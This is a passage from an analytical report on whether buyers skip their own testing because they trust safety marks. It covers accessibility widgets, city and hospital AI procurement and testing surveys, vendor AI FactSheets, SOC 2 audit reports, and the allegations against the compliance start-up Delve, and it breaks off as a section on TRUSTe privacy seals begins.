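The FTC's case is not evidence of which of these motives buyers had. Like California's regulator in the Tesla case, the FTC challenged the seller's claims and did not have to show how many buyers had relied on them. The customers' suits provide a little more evidence. BloomsyBox and the three accessiBe customers bought their widgets before the lawsuits they complain about, so they were not reacting to those suits, though they may have received earlier threats. They claim that the advertising persuaded them to buy, but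 this does not establish that they would otherwise have paid for repairs, and as plaintiffs they have a financial reason to stress their reliance.

accessiBe's own survey suggests that many owners would have done little. It collected answers from more than 300 e-commerce leaders and members of the disability community. Of the respondents, 71% were worried about legal risk, but only 43% put resources into accessibility, so at least 28% were worried and spent nothing. The survey also found that 43% of the e-commerce leaders had already faced legal action, which makes buying under threat a realistic explanation for many others.

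Doing nothing can be cheaper for the owner, even if it is bad for disabled visitors. Suppose a small shop has a 2% chance of a lawsuit each year (an invented figure) and would settle for $15,000. Its expected cost is $300 a year, before legal fees. That would not justify an expensive audit, and Seyfarth Shaw says auditing and repairing a site's code can be costly and slow. The owner might buy a $490 widget for peace of mind without ever considering repairs.

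Others believe that displacement is common. The company Accessible Web told the FTC that owners who use ineffective products with good intentions are slower to adopt better ones. *From Struggle to Success* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for screen-reader users, cites research that widgets create a false sense of compliance. Both claims are plausible, but owners with a false sense of compliance may still repair their code, and neither source measures how many repairs owners dropped. Archived copies of websites could show whether owners stopped repairing their code once they installed a widget. If they did, while owners of similar sites without one continued, displacement would be the likely explanation.

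Owners who remained liable had good reason to test the widget before relying on it. accessiBe offered a free seven-day trial, long enough for an owner to try buying something from the site with only a keyboard. That would have exposed some of the traps the FTC found. A sighted owner would have been much less likely to notice a screen reader describing the steak as bread.

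## How cities and hospitals check the AI they buy

Small businesses that install a website widget seldom employ anyone who could test it, but cities and hospitals have lawyers, IT departments and formal purchasing rules. Researchers have asked cities and hospitals how they check AI, and the answers show that many buy it without testing how well it works for their own residents or patients. It is much less clear whether safety marks cause this, since a buyer may also skip testing because it lacks staff, cannot get access to the system or has no duty to test.

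### How American cities buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who work on technology purchasing or oversight for seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most were large, so the findings may not hold for the many small local governments.

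A full purchase starts with a public request for proposals. Vendors reply in writing, a panel of employees scores the replies, and the leading candidates give demonstrations. The city then signs a contract. If the vendor keeps its system behind a paywall and offers no trial, the city can't evaluate the system locally before buying it. After one system turned out to cause harm, three employees regretted how they had negotiated the contract. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

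Many AI purchases skip most of these steps. Cities let staff buy items below a price limit without competitive bidding, often with a government purchasing card, and free or inexpensive AI tools fall below that limit. A procurement director explained that the limit is meant to sort purchases by risk, but price is a poor measure of risk for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Donated systems can also escape review, and Johnson and colleagues note that Palantir donated predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

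Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already signed, often without negotiating new terms. The city then relies on the other government's purchase in place of its own checks, much as a buyer might rely on a safety mark. But the other government was buying for itself and may not have asked what the city needs to know.

Some cities have closed these gaps. One sends even donated products through a central review, and three have set up a separate AI review that can cover free and low-cost tools. Elsewhere, the IT department's ordinary software review was often the only check. It typically covered security, ease of use and set-up, and compatibility with the city's other systems. Reviewers usually did not check whether the product worked, or whether it would work on data unlike its training data, because they assumed software does what its makers programmed it to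 do.

Johnson and colleagues also found that vendors did not volunteer basic information about their systems. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Many employees, particularly in smaller cities, were unsure what to ask. "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," one procurement specialist said.

A security certificate could replace part of such an IT review, but it could not replace accuracy tests, because most of these cities had never included them in their process.

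### What vendors disclose on the AI FactSheet

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 public-sector members. To try to get better answers from vendors, it uses an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and bias, and it keeps a searchable registry of the replies. Vendors usually have to complete a FactSheet before joining the coalition or selling to its members.

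Vendors fill in the FactSheet themselves. The coalition mainly checks whether the form is complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate and technically sound. A vendor's system can therefore be listed in the registry without anyone having verified the answers. But in its open letter, the coalition says the form helps provide evidence that a system is "safe to implement in our jurisdictions", which could lead a buyer to expect more checking than the coalition does.

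*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, examined the answers in 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers with expertise in evaluating AI scored the answers separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, on which 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure.

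Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven the highest. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. More than half of the FactSheets (21) gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

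The numbers that vendors did report were hard to interpret. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". A city chatbot that answered every question about opening hours correctly and every question about benefits wrongly would score 90% on a test with nine questions about opening hours for each one about benefits. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare two products on the same test. Some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time.

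These scores measure disclosure rather than safety, so a vendor with a poor score may still have tested its product thoroughly. In interviews with nine vendors and ten agency employees, vendors gave several reasons for withholding information. Competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws. Many vendors also build on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and don't know what data it was trained on. Some buyers also showed little interest in technical detail. "We don't want to get technical," said a finance specialist who works for a city.

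The researchers volunteered with the coalition, and its leaders were partners in the research. This gave the researchers access but also some stake in the form's success. They had to decide themselves which FactSheet questions matched each part of the scale, so another team might have given somewhat different scores. That team would probably not have found much more performance data, though, because it takes little judgement to see whether a number is missing.

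### Security certificates as a rule of thumb

Kuehnert and colleagues report that agencies often rely on SOC 2 security reports or on certificates against ISO standards. The agencies use them as heuristics, or rules of thumb, for whether a vendor follows sound basic practices. The researchers found no comparable certification for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular use. For those questions, agencies have to fall back on the vendor's own answers, which are often vague. (Newer certificates for AI companies aim to fill part of this gap.)

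This is direct evidence that public buyers of AI use marks to save effort, which may be sensible for security. It does not show that they rely on marks too much. Kuehnert and colleagues do not count how many agencies use certificates this way or record whether any of them asked fewer questions as a result. The study also cannot show how often agencies make the scope error of letting a security certificate reassure them about the whole product.

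The greater danger may come from how the certificate fits into the cities' existing process. If an IT review mainly covers security and compatibility, a product with a good security report can pass nearly all of it. An inaccurate product can then get through even if everyone understands that the report doesn't cover accuracy.

The coalition has also considered rewarding vendors for their answers. The researchers asked vendors about badges with higher levels for better FactSheets, and in their paper they advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone. Badges could encourage vendors to write fuller answers. But unless someone also tested the products, the badges would reward good documentation, which a buyer could easily mistake for good performance.

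### The case for the FactSheet as a starting point

Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in the FactSheet, mainly as a way to start a conversation between a vendor and a government. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". The answer is almost worthless as evidence about bias, but it gives the buyer obvious follow-up questions about who reviews the results, how many they review and what they do when they find a problem.

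The researchers also think that vendors disclose more as trust develops. A city privacy specialist said one vendor gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". Private conversations may also suit vendors that worry about competitors reading a public form, though some vendors assume that anything they write to an agency could become public.

This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from interviews. The study did not follow purchases to see whether vague answers led to better ones. The argument also assumes buyers know which questions to ask next, but many of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed did not. Kuehnert and colleagues accept that conversation is not enough for a technical evaluation and recommend adding independent audits, pilots or system tests.

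### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals have used predictive models for decades, for example to estimate which patients are likely to fall or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model that worked well elsewhere may do worse on a particular hospital's patients, so researchers recommend that hospitals evaluate models locally.

In 2023, the American Hospital Association asked hospitals for the first time whether they test their predictive models for accuracy and bias. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues analysed the answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, published in Health Affairs in January 2025. AHCJ's *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that 2,547 hospitals (58%) responded and that the analysis covered 2,425. Of these, 65%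 used predictive models. Among the users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own organisation's data and 44% had tested them for bias.

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* explains that the 61% and 44% figures count only hospitals that tested "most or all" of their models. The remaining hospitals include those that tested only a few, although news reports often gave the impression that the rest did no testing.

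The US government's health technology office, ONC, published newer figures in September 2025, from a 2024 survey that 2,253 hospitals answered. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 82% had tested at least a few for accuracy and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. These shares had barely changed since 2023, but the share that tested most or all of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

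Many of the other hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21% about bias. If these hospitals are part of the same total, as the figures suggest, only about 3% reported no accuracy tests and about 5% no bias tests. The association asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, but IT staff were the group hospitals least often held responsible for evaluating models. A clinical committee may therefore have run tests at some of the hospitals that answered "don't know", but some hospitals' technology leaders could not tell whether anyone had tested the models in use.

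All these figures come from hospitals' own descriptions of their work. The survey did not cover how large the tests were, whether they took place before or after purchase, or what hospitals did after a bad result.

### Resources and the record vendor

The share of hospitals that tested most or all of their predictive models varies widely by type of hospital. The table gives ONC's figures. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is far from any other general hospital. The leading record vendor is the company that sells the most electronic health record software.

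| Hospitals using predictive models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
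| Customers of other record vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

The gap in accuracy testing between system members and independent hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year, and the gap in bias testing roughly doubled. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so their small fall in accuracy testing could be due to chance. The survey's wording also favours system members, because it covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A system could test a model once and all its hospitals could answer yes. Sharing a test saves money, but it may miss problems at a member hospital with unusual patients.

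In the 2023 data, 79% of hospitals got at least some of their models from their record vendor, and Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% used models from no other source. These models are easy to adopt because they come with software that the hospital already uses. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test, and suggest that developing and testing models require similar skills.

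Another possible explanation for the finding is that a hospital that builds its own model has more reason to test it, because no vendor vouches for it. The survey cannot separate the two explanations because its questions covered all of a hospital's models together. The answers therefore don't show whether a hospital tested only the models it built or tested built and bought models equally.

In 2024, customers of the leading record vendor tested their AI models much more than other hospitals did. This is some evidence against the idea that hospitals skip tests because they trust a big name. However, hospitals that choose the leading vendor may also have more money and staff, and they could still be testing less than they would if the same models came from an unknown company.

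*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey to examine whether hospitals that evaluated their models more carefully also adopted generative AI sooner. It counts three practices: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring a model once it is in use. Among hospitals with predictive models, 47% applied all three to most or all of their models, and 33% applied none of them that widely.

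The researchers then compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to start within a year. After adjusting for other differences, they found that hospitals with all three practices were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals with just one. Hospitals that got predictive models from their record vendor were 22 points more likely to be current users than hospitals that used only other sources. Everson and colleagues conclude that a hospital's record vendor and resources may drive adoption more than its ability to evaluate AI.

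Hospitals with none of the three practices were also less likely to be early users than those with one, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern. Because the survey covered a single point in time, it cannot show that testing slowed adoption at any hospital.

Hospitals have adopted much more AI since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most often to write clinical notes from recordings of patients' visits. Of those, 85% used tools from companies other than their record vendor. Only 29% had developed any themselves, compared with 55% of hospitals with predictive models. If building models gives a hospital the skills to test them, fewer hospitals are gaining those skills with generative AI. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals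 tested these tools.

### Why buyers do not test

Lack of capacity is the best-supported explanation. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that hospitals with more resources are more likely both to use AI and to evaluate it. Besides the gaps in the table, the 2023 data showed more testing at hospitals with high operating margins. Employees in the cities admitted that they did not know enough to question vendors.

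But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because some organisations with the means to test evidently had not made it a priority. In 2024, large hospitals (400 beds or more) were no more likely to test for accuracy than medium-sized ones (74% and 75%). Before the national survey, Nong had interviewed people at 13 academic medical centres, which tend to be among the better-equipped hospitals. Some had a committee that reviewed every AI tool, but at others a single person decided which tools to use. Interviewees at only four of the centres described any consideration of fairness between groups of patients.

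Hospitals may skip testing partly because nobody requires it. AHCJ lists the perception that testing is not required among the reasons Nong and colleagues suggest, along with cost, weak financial incentives and underestimation of the harm. A federal rule required developers of certified record software to give hospitals information about their models, which makes evaluation easier but doesn't replace it. The rule came out between the 2023 and 2024 surveys and may have prompted some of the extra testing. Testing at independent hospitals hardly changed under the same rule, which suggests that the information mainly helps hospitals with staff to use it.

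Hospitals also seem to test AI less when they think it is less risky. Those that used models to predict risks for inpatients were more likely to report evaluating models locally than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and colleagues think hospitals may wrongly assume that administrative models are low-risk. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool in their record software. It estimated patients' chance of missing an appointment partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked those with a high estimated chance. If both patients booked for a slot came, each got less time. The health system chose to offer flexible times, telehealth and help with transport or childcare instead of double-booking.

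Lack of access explains limited testing better for cities than for hospitals. A city that has to sign a contract before it can use a product cannot test it first, however skilled its staff are. Hospitals that already use a model can compare its warnings with what later happened to patients. This lets them work out its sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition that it flags) and compare false alarms across groups without seeing its code.

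*Fairness Theatre* illustrates how a buyer can test a model for bias without being able to fix it. Vendor contracts generally prevent colleges from inspecting or changing the models that predict which students will struggle. The researchers applied similar limits to a research model, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. They could still measure how the model's errors fell on different groups, but adjusting only its outputs shifted the errors between groups without consistently reducing the gaps. Secrecy about a model's design therefore better explains why buyers fail to correct bias than why they fail to look for it.

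The studies test trust in a mark or vendor less than the other explanations. The city interviews show that some agencies rely on certificates, but not that these agencies would otherwise have run a test. None of the hospital studies reports whether a model had a certificate, and none surveyed hospitals that skipped a test about whether they had trusted the vendor. The link between resources and testing therefore supports the capacity explanation but doesn't rule out trust, because hospitals with few staff may also be the most willing to take a vendor's word.

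Comparing models within the same hospital would separate these explanations better. If the same staff tested a hospital's uncertified models but not its certified ones, and both kinds carried similar risks, lack of capacity could not explain the difference.

If a hospital has never been able to test AI models, a safety mark cannot cause it to skip tests. According to Tradeoffs, Nong describes such hospitals as having "two bad choices": use tools they cannot validate, or go without AI and its possible benefits. An informative mark could help them choose, but an uninformative one could persuade them to buy a product they would otherwise have avoided, and patients could still be harmed.

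## SOC 2 reports in security reviews, and the Delve allegations

Some city agencies use SOC 2 reports as a rule of thumb, and large customers of business software expect almost every vendor to have one. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of producing hundreds of them without real audits. Delve denies this. Its customers included several AI companies, such as the app builder Lovable. A buyer would have had trouble telling one of the disputed reports from a sound one.

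### How a vendor gets a report

A vendor that wants a SOC 2 report decides which of its systems the report will cover and writes a description of them. It then hires an accounting firm to examine the systems' controls, meaning safeguards and procedures such as closing a departing employee's account within a day. Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes the report as independent assurance to customers that the vendor's controls are "suitably designed and operating effectively". The journal belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for these reports.

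The vendor also chooses which criteria the report covers. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, comes closest to what many AI buyers worry about, but it is optional. Even a report that includes it does not test whether a language model's answers are true.

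A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For example, the auditor may pick 25 employees who left during that time and check when each one lost access. If two of them kept it too long, the report lists an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if they judge that the vendor met the criteria overall, so a reader who stops at the opinion will miss the exceptions.

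The report lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as deciding which of their staff can see which records. The vendor may exclude its suppliers' controls, typically those of the company that hosts its servers, and refer readers to the suppliers' own reports.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion with the evidence attached. Vendors often advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified", but Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that the report is not a certification. Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says a Type II report was "never meant to be a security guarantee", because it covers only certain controls over a limited period.

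### A clean report that leaves out the AI

In this invented example, the university that wants a tool to summarise advisers' notes receives a report from a vendor called Northfield.

| Part of the report | What Northfield's report states | What it means for the university |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Clean | Northfield met the chosen criteria for the system described |
| Type and period | Type II, January to June | The AI summariser went on sale in September |
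| Criteria | Security only | The auditor did not examine accuracy or privacy |
| System | The student-records platform | The summariser runs on separate servers |
| Suppliers | Excluded | The company that runs the language model will receive the notes, but the auditor did not examine it |
| Exceptions | Two of 25 former employees kept access for over a week | Northfield should explain what it has changed |
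| Customer's controls | The customer sets staff permissions | Loose settings could let the summariser show notes to the wrong adviser |

Even if every statement in this report is true and every test is sound, the university would learn nothing from it about the feature it wants to buy. If Northfield's website displays a SOC 2 badge next to the summariser, a hurried reviewer could easily assume that the report covers the summariser. A reviewer who opens the report can find the mismatch in minutes by comparing the system, period and criteria it covers with the order form.

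### How buyers use the reports

Practice varies widely, as Virginia Tech and Wheaton College showed. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the anonymous post that contains the allegations, describes a similar range from the seller's side. Its author, who claims to work for a former Delve customer, says that quite a few large companies "won't even look at your report" and just tick an internal box, while others don't accept the report as sufficient proof and send questionnaires or ask for the documents behind it.

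This is an account of displacement, but a seller can tell only that one customer never requested the report, not how closely another read it. The post also gives no count of either type of customer. According to the author, one of Delve's founders claimed that practically all Fortune 500 companies accept its reports blindly. If so, the founder was making a sales pitch to a customer who was thinking of leaving.

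Some buyers may settle for a summary instead of the auditor's report. Delve's customers could publish a "trust page", a web page listing their security measures. DeepDelver alleges that the page was fully filled in before the customer had done any compliance work, and that it listed data-recovery exercises the customer had never carried out. Whether or not that is accurate, trust pages are self-reported, so a buyer who accepts one in place of the auditor's report is relying on the vendor's claims rather than a third party's assessment.

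Questionnaires can fail in a less obvious way when the answers and the audit report come from the same templates. Delve's software answered about 70% of one buyer's questions for the author's company, using policies the company had adopted from Delve's templates. The author admits that dozens of the answers were untrue and that the company kept quiet. A buyer who checked them against the audit report would have found that the two agreed. Asking for the results of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, worked better because the company had never had one done. It lost several deals while trying to put its security in order.

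KPMG's *Beyond compliance* describes displacement most directly, though it concerns SOC 1, a related report on controls that affect customers' financial accounts. KPMG writes that as companies move their accounting software to outside providers, SOC 1 reports are "often replacing" the risk assessment and testing that financial auditors used to do on software at the client's own site. These auditors know what the reports cover, so the change may be a sensible division of labour, but it shows that trained professionals also substitute a report for their own tests.

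Some evidence points in the other direction. Wolf & Company's *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* claims that customers and regulators increasingly examine whether the audit firm is credible and the controls are relevant. But Wolf & Company and KPMG both sell SOC audits and gain if buyers start rejecting cheap reports. Neither offers figures on how many buyers make these checks.

Comparing breach rates between vendors with and without SOC 2 reports could mislead buyers about whether audits improve security. Vendors with reports tend to serve larger customers and hold more valuable data, which attracts attackers. They may also be better at noticing breaches and quicker to disclose them. An audit could therefore improve security even if audited vendors reported more breaches than others. It would be fairer to compare similar vendors before and after their first audit, or to compare vendors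 whose auditors differ in strictness.

### Auditors paid by the company they audit

A vendor that wants a clean report quickly has a reason to hire an undemanding auditor, and an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client. Credit rating agencies face the same conflict when bond issuers pay them for ratings. Software buyers bear the consequences of a weak audit but usually have no say in who conducts it.

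Professional rules are supposed to counter this pressure. Auditors must be independent of the companies they examine, and firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect samples of their work. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) notes that anyone can look up a firm's peer review in an AICPA database, but that readers easily overlook it. But Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review.

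Compliance software companies such as Delve and its competitor Vanta collect evidence of a vendor's controls and organise it for the audit, and some also introduce vendors to auditors. An audit firm that gets most of its clients through one platform has to satisfy the company that runs it as well as the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns auditors about contracts that limit their freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in such arrangements.

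Accountants were worried about fast, cheap SOC reports before Delve was known outside the industry. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* called the SOC report "a badge of trust" at risk from vendors promising faster, cheaper reports. By August, RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) was comparing the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Some of this alarm is self-interested, since RISCPoint is a compliance firm and established accountants lose business to cheap competitors. Low prices also don't prove that audits are poor, because software can gather evidence more cheaply than people can without changing the auditor's tests.

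The price DeepDelver reports is harder to explain that way. Delve first offered a SOC 2 package for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 certificate (another security standard) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, that would be $30 an hour. The customer had good reason to be suspicious but, by the author's own account, signed anyway because it wanted to get compliance over with. The buyers who later received the report would not have seen the price.

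### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. It promised to make customers compliant in days instead of months. The company went through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* puts Delve's valuation at $300 million.

In late December 2025, an anonymous emailer told hundreds of customers that Delve had exposed their audit reports through a public spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik replied that human error had made a document public but that the email's claims were false. He assured customers there was "no impact to the validity of your audit report". DeepDelver's post analysing the leaked files followed in March.

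The table lists the post's main accusations and Delve's answers. The answers come mostly from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Subject | Allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reports | Delve generated them, including the auditors' conclusions | Delve supplies drafts from auditors' templates, and auditors issue the final reports |
| Testing | Audit firms signed without doing their own tests | Licensed auditors test the controls independently |
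| Evidence | Delve supplied fake evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never happened | These were templates for customers to edit |
| Audit firms | Most were Indian "certification mills" posing as American firms | They are established, accredited firms, and customers can choose their own |

Both sides agree that a document linking to draft reports became public and that the reports share wording, but they disagree about what the shared wording means.

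DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files. The most widely repeated figure, 493 out of 494, is the number that contain the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. IANS reported it as "nearly identical boilerplate language", which readers could take to mean that the reports as a whole were nearly identical. The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud because it comes from the part where a vendor describes its own system, and Delve is right that companies using the same templates for the same standard will produce similar descriptions.

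The test results are much harder to explain, because they are supposed to record what an auditor found at each company. DeepDelver says that all 259 Type II reports in the leak contained the same results, down to a missing word in one sentence. According to every report, the auditor could not test how the company deletes departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer in that period (an invented figure), the chance that none of 250 companies lost one would be 0.95²⁵⁰, or about one in 370,000. The leaked files include some tests and duplicates, so the true number of companies is lower, but this would still be very unlikely.

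If the count is right, someone wrote these results without looking at what had happened at each company. Delve's main defence is that they were drafts and the auditors did their testing afterwards. DeepDelver responds by comparing drafts with finished reports. In the examples shown, from the companies Ziina and Cluely, the text was the same except for a digital signature. An auditor who had tested the controls would probably have corrected at least the sentence with the missing word. Another draft had one audit firm's name and a different firm's licence number.

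This is strong evidence for part of the accusation, and DeepDelver published the files so that others could check it. It is weaker evidence about what the auditors did, since nobody outside the firms has seen their working papers. It also doesn't establish what each person at Delve knew. The author has a grievance, writes anonymously, and says people are guilty of fraud though no court has tried them.

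A company can be secure even if its audit was bad. Scape, a Delve customer, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist independently of Delve and that only their verification is in question. That may well be true, but a buyer now has only Scape's word for it, and the SOC 2 report was meant to provide independent evidence.

### What happened to Delve

Delve soon offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, without accepting the allegations. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik), its founders conceded that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". They said Delve would drop audit firms that did not meet its standards and halt any automation that interacted with audits.

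These concessions are hard to reconcile with Delve's earlier description of the auditors as established firms used across the industry. But a company might also make them to calm worried customers, and the founders did not admit that any report was false. They blamed a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences to copy its data. Even if that is true, it has no bearing on whether the test results in the leaked files are genuine.

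Several customers left Delve for other platforms, including Lovable, 11x and Wispr Flow, according to Inc. Y Combinator removed Delve from its public list of companies, and Kocalar confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. An investor or sponsor can leave to protect its reputation, so Y Combinator's departure doesn't show whether the allegations are true.

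The official response has mainly concerned auditors. The AICPA says in a notice on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards or avoided peer review, and to refer cases to state regulators where auditors had no licence. The notice gives no findings. The AICPA can discipline its members, but not a software company that employs no auditors.

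The AICPA has tightened its supervision more generally. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a plan to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms with SOC 2 clients from June 2026 and contact the reviewers early. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Closer peer review is more relevant to the Delve allegations than better criteria, because better criteria make no difference if an auditor never applies them.

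### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, software that lets a company's programs use models from many providers through a single connection. It handles the keys to the company's accounts with those providers, which makes it a valuable target. In late March 2026, days after DeepDelver's post, credential-stealing malware infected LiteLLM's open-source project, which millions of people use. TechCrunch noted in headlines collected in Toolradar's *LiteLLM in the Media* that LiteLLM had obtained two security certifications through Delve.

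LiteLLM then dropped Delve. Its technology chief, Ishaan Jaffer, said it would seek new certifications through Vanta and hire an independent auditor to verify its controls, according to AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. LiteLLM has since announced a new Type II report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

The timing does not show that a sham audit let the malware in. The allegations concern Delve's reports in general and do not establish that LiteLLM's own audits were unsound, and even a thorough audit might not have stopped the attack. A SOC 2 report can cover a vendor's paid, hosted service and exclude the free package that anyone can download. The auditor also examines past events. Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every code change, and the auditor samples 25 changes and finds that all were approved.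 An attacker who steals the password for publishing new versions can still skip the approval step, perhaps months after the audit period ended.

A thorough audit could still have helped. The security criteria cover access to sensitive systems and control over changes, so if the release process was in scope, an auditor might have noticed that too many people could publish a release. At most, a genuine report would have made some weaknesses more likely to be found.

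Another of LiteLLM's problems that month shows what such audits tend to miss. LiteLLM (2026) reports that when customers added certain custom guardrails (checks on the text passing through the gateway), the system could write secret keys into its logs in plain text. An auditor who asks whether a vendor keeps logs would see that it does, but to find this flaw, someone would have had to test the software with a guardrail switched on and then read the logs.

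The malware led to lawsuits. Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI models, suffered a data breach that ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five lawsuits Mercor data breach litigation breakdown* connects to the LiteLLM compromise. Most of the reported claims concern Mercor's own security, but CorrMag reports that one suit also names Delve and LiteLLM's maker, BerriAI. That complaint refers to the whistleblower's allegations. To win against Delve, the plaintiff would presumably have to connect Delve's work to the breach, which is difficult for the reasons above.

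It is also unclear whether anyone dropped a security check because of LiteLLM's certificates. Developers can install open-source software without asking a purchasing department, and many probably never saw the certificates. Those users may not have planned a security review in the first place.

### The case for shared reports

Without a shared report, every customer would have to inspect every vendor itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor has 1,000 customers and each spends 20 hours on a security review, for a total of 20,000 hours. If an auditor instead spends 400 hours on one examination and each customer spends two hours reading the report, the total is 2,400 hours. Even if each customer then spent another five hours testing the AI feature it wants, the total would be 7,400 hours. The saving is worthwhile only if the auditor actually carries out the examination.

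The two hours of reading are worthwhile because SOC 2 reports contain much of the information buyers need to avoid over-relying on them. In one of the leaked reports, Duos Edge, part of a Nasdaq-listed company, stated in its description and its signed assertion that the audit covered all five criteria, but DeepDelver found that the testing section contained only security controls. Any customer who compared the description with the testing section could have found the discrepancy without a leak or any technical skill.

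Joseph Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, draws a similar lesson for buyers in *The Delve Scandal*, warning in its full title against treating SOC 2 as a "check-the-box exercise". IANS more specifically suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests and whether it has a business relationship with the compliance platform. It also advises companies to pick five to ten of their own published controls at random and confirm that the evidence exists.

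A buyer could ask a vendor to do the same. If half of the controls were fictitious, the chance that five picked at random would all be genuine is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If only one in ten were fictitious, that chance rises to about 59%. A spot check takes little effort and would probably expose wholesale fabrication, but it would often miss a single false claim.

Even a buyer who reads carefully can't tell from one report that hundreds of other companies received the same test results. DeepDelver discovered the repetition only by searching all the leaked files at once. A large bank or hospital group may already hold hundreds of vendors' reports and could run the same search on them.

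## Privacy seals on websites: TRUSTe

Website seals are easier to test than SOC 2 reports because a researcher can visit sites with and without a seal and record what happens. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School used such records to examine TRUSTe, the best-known privacy seal of the 2000s, and found that sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it.

### What the seal certified

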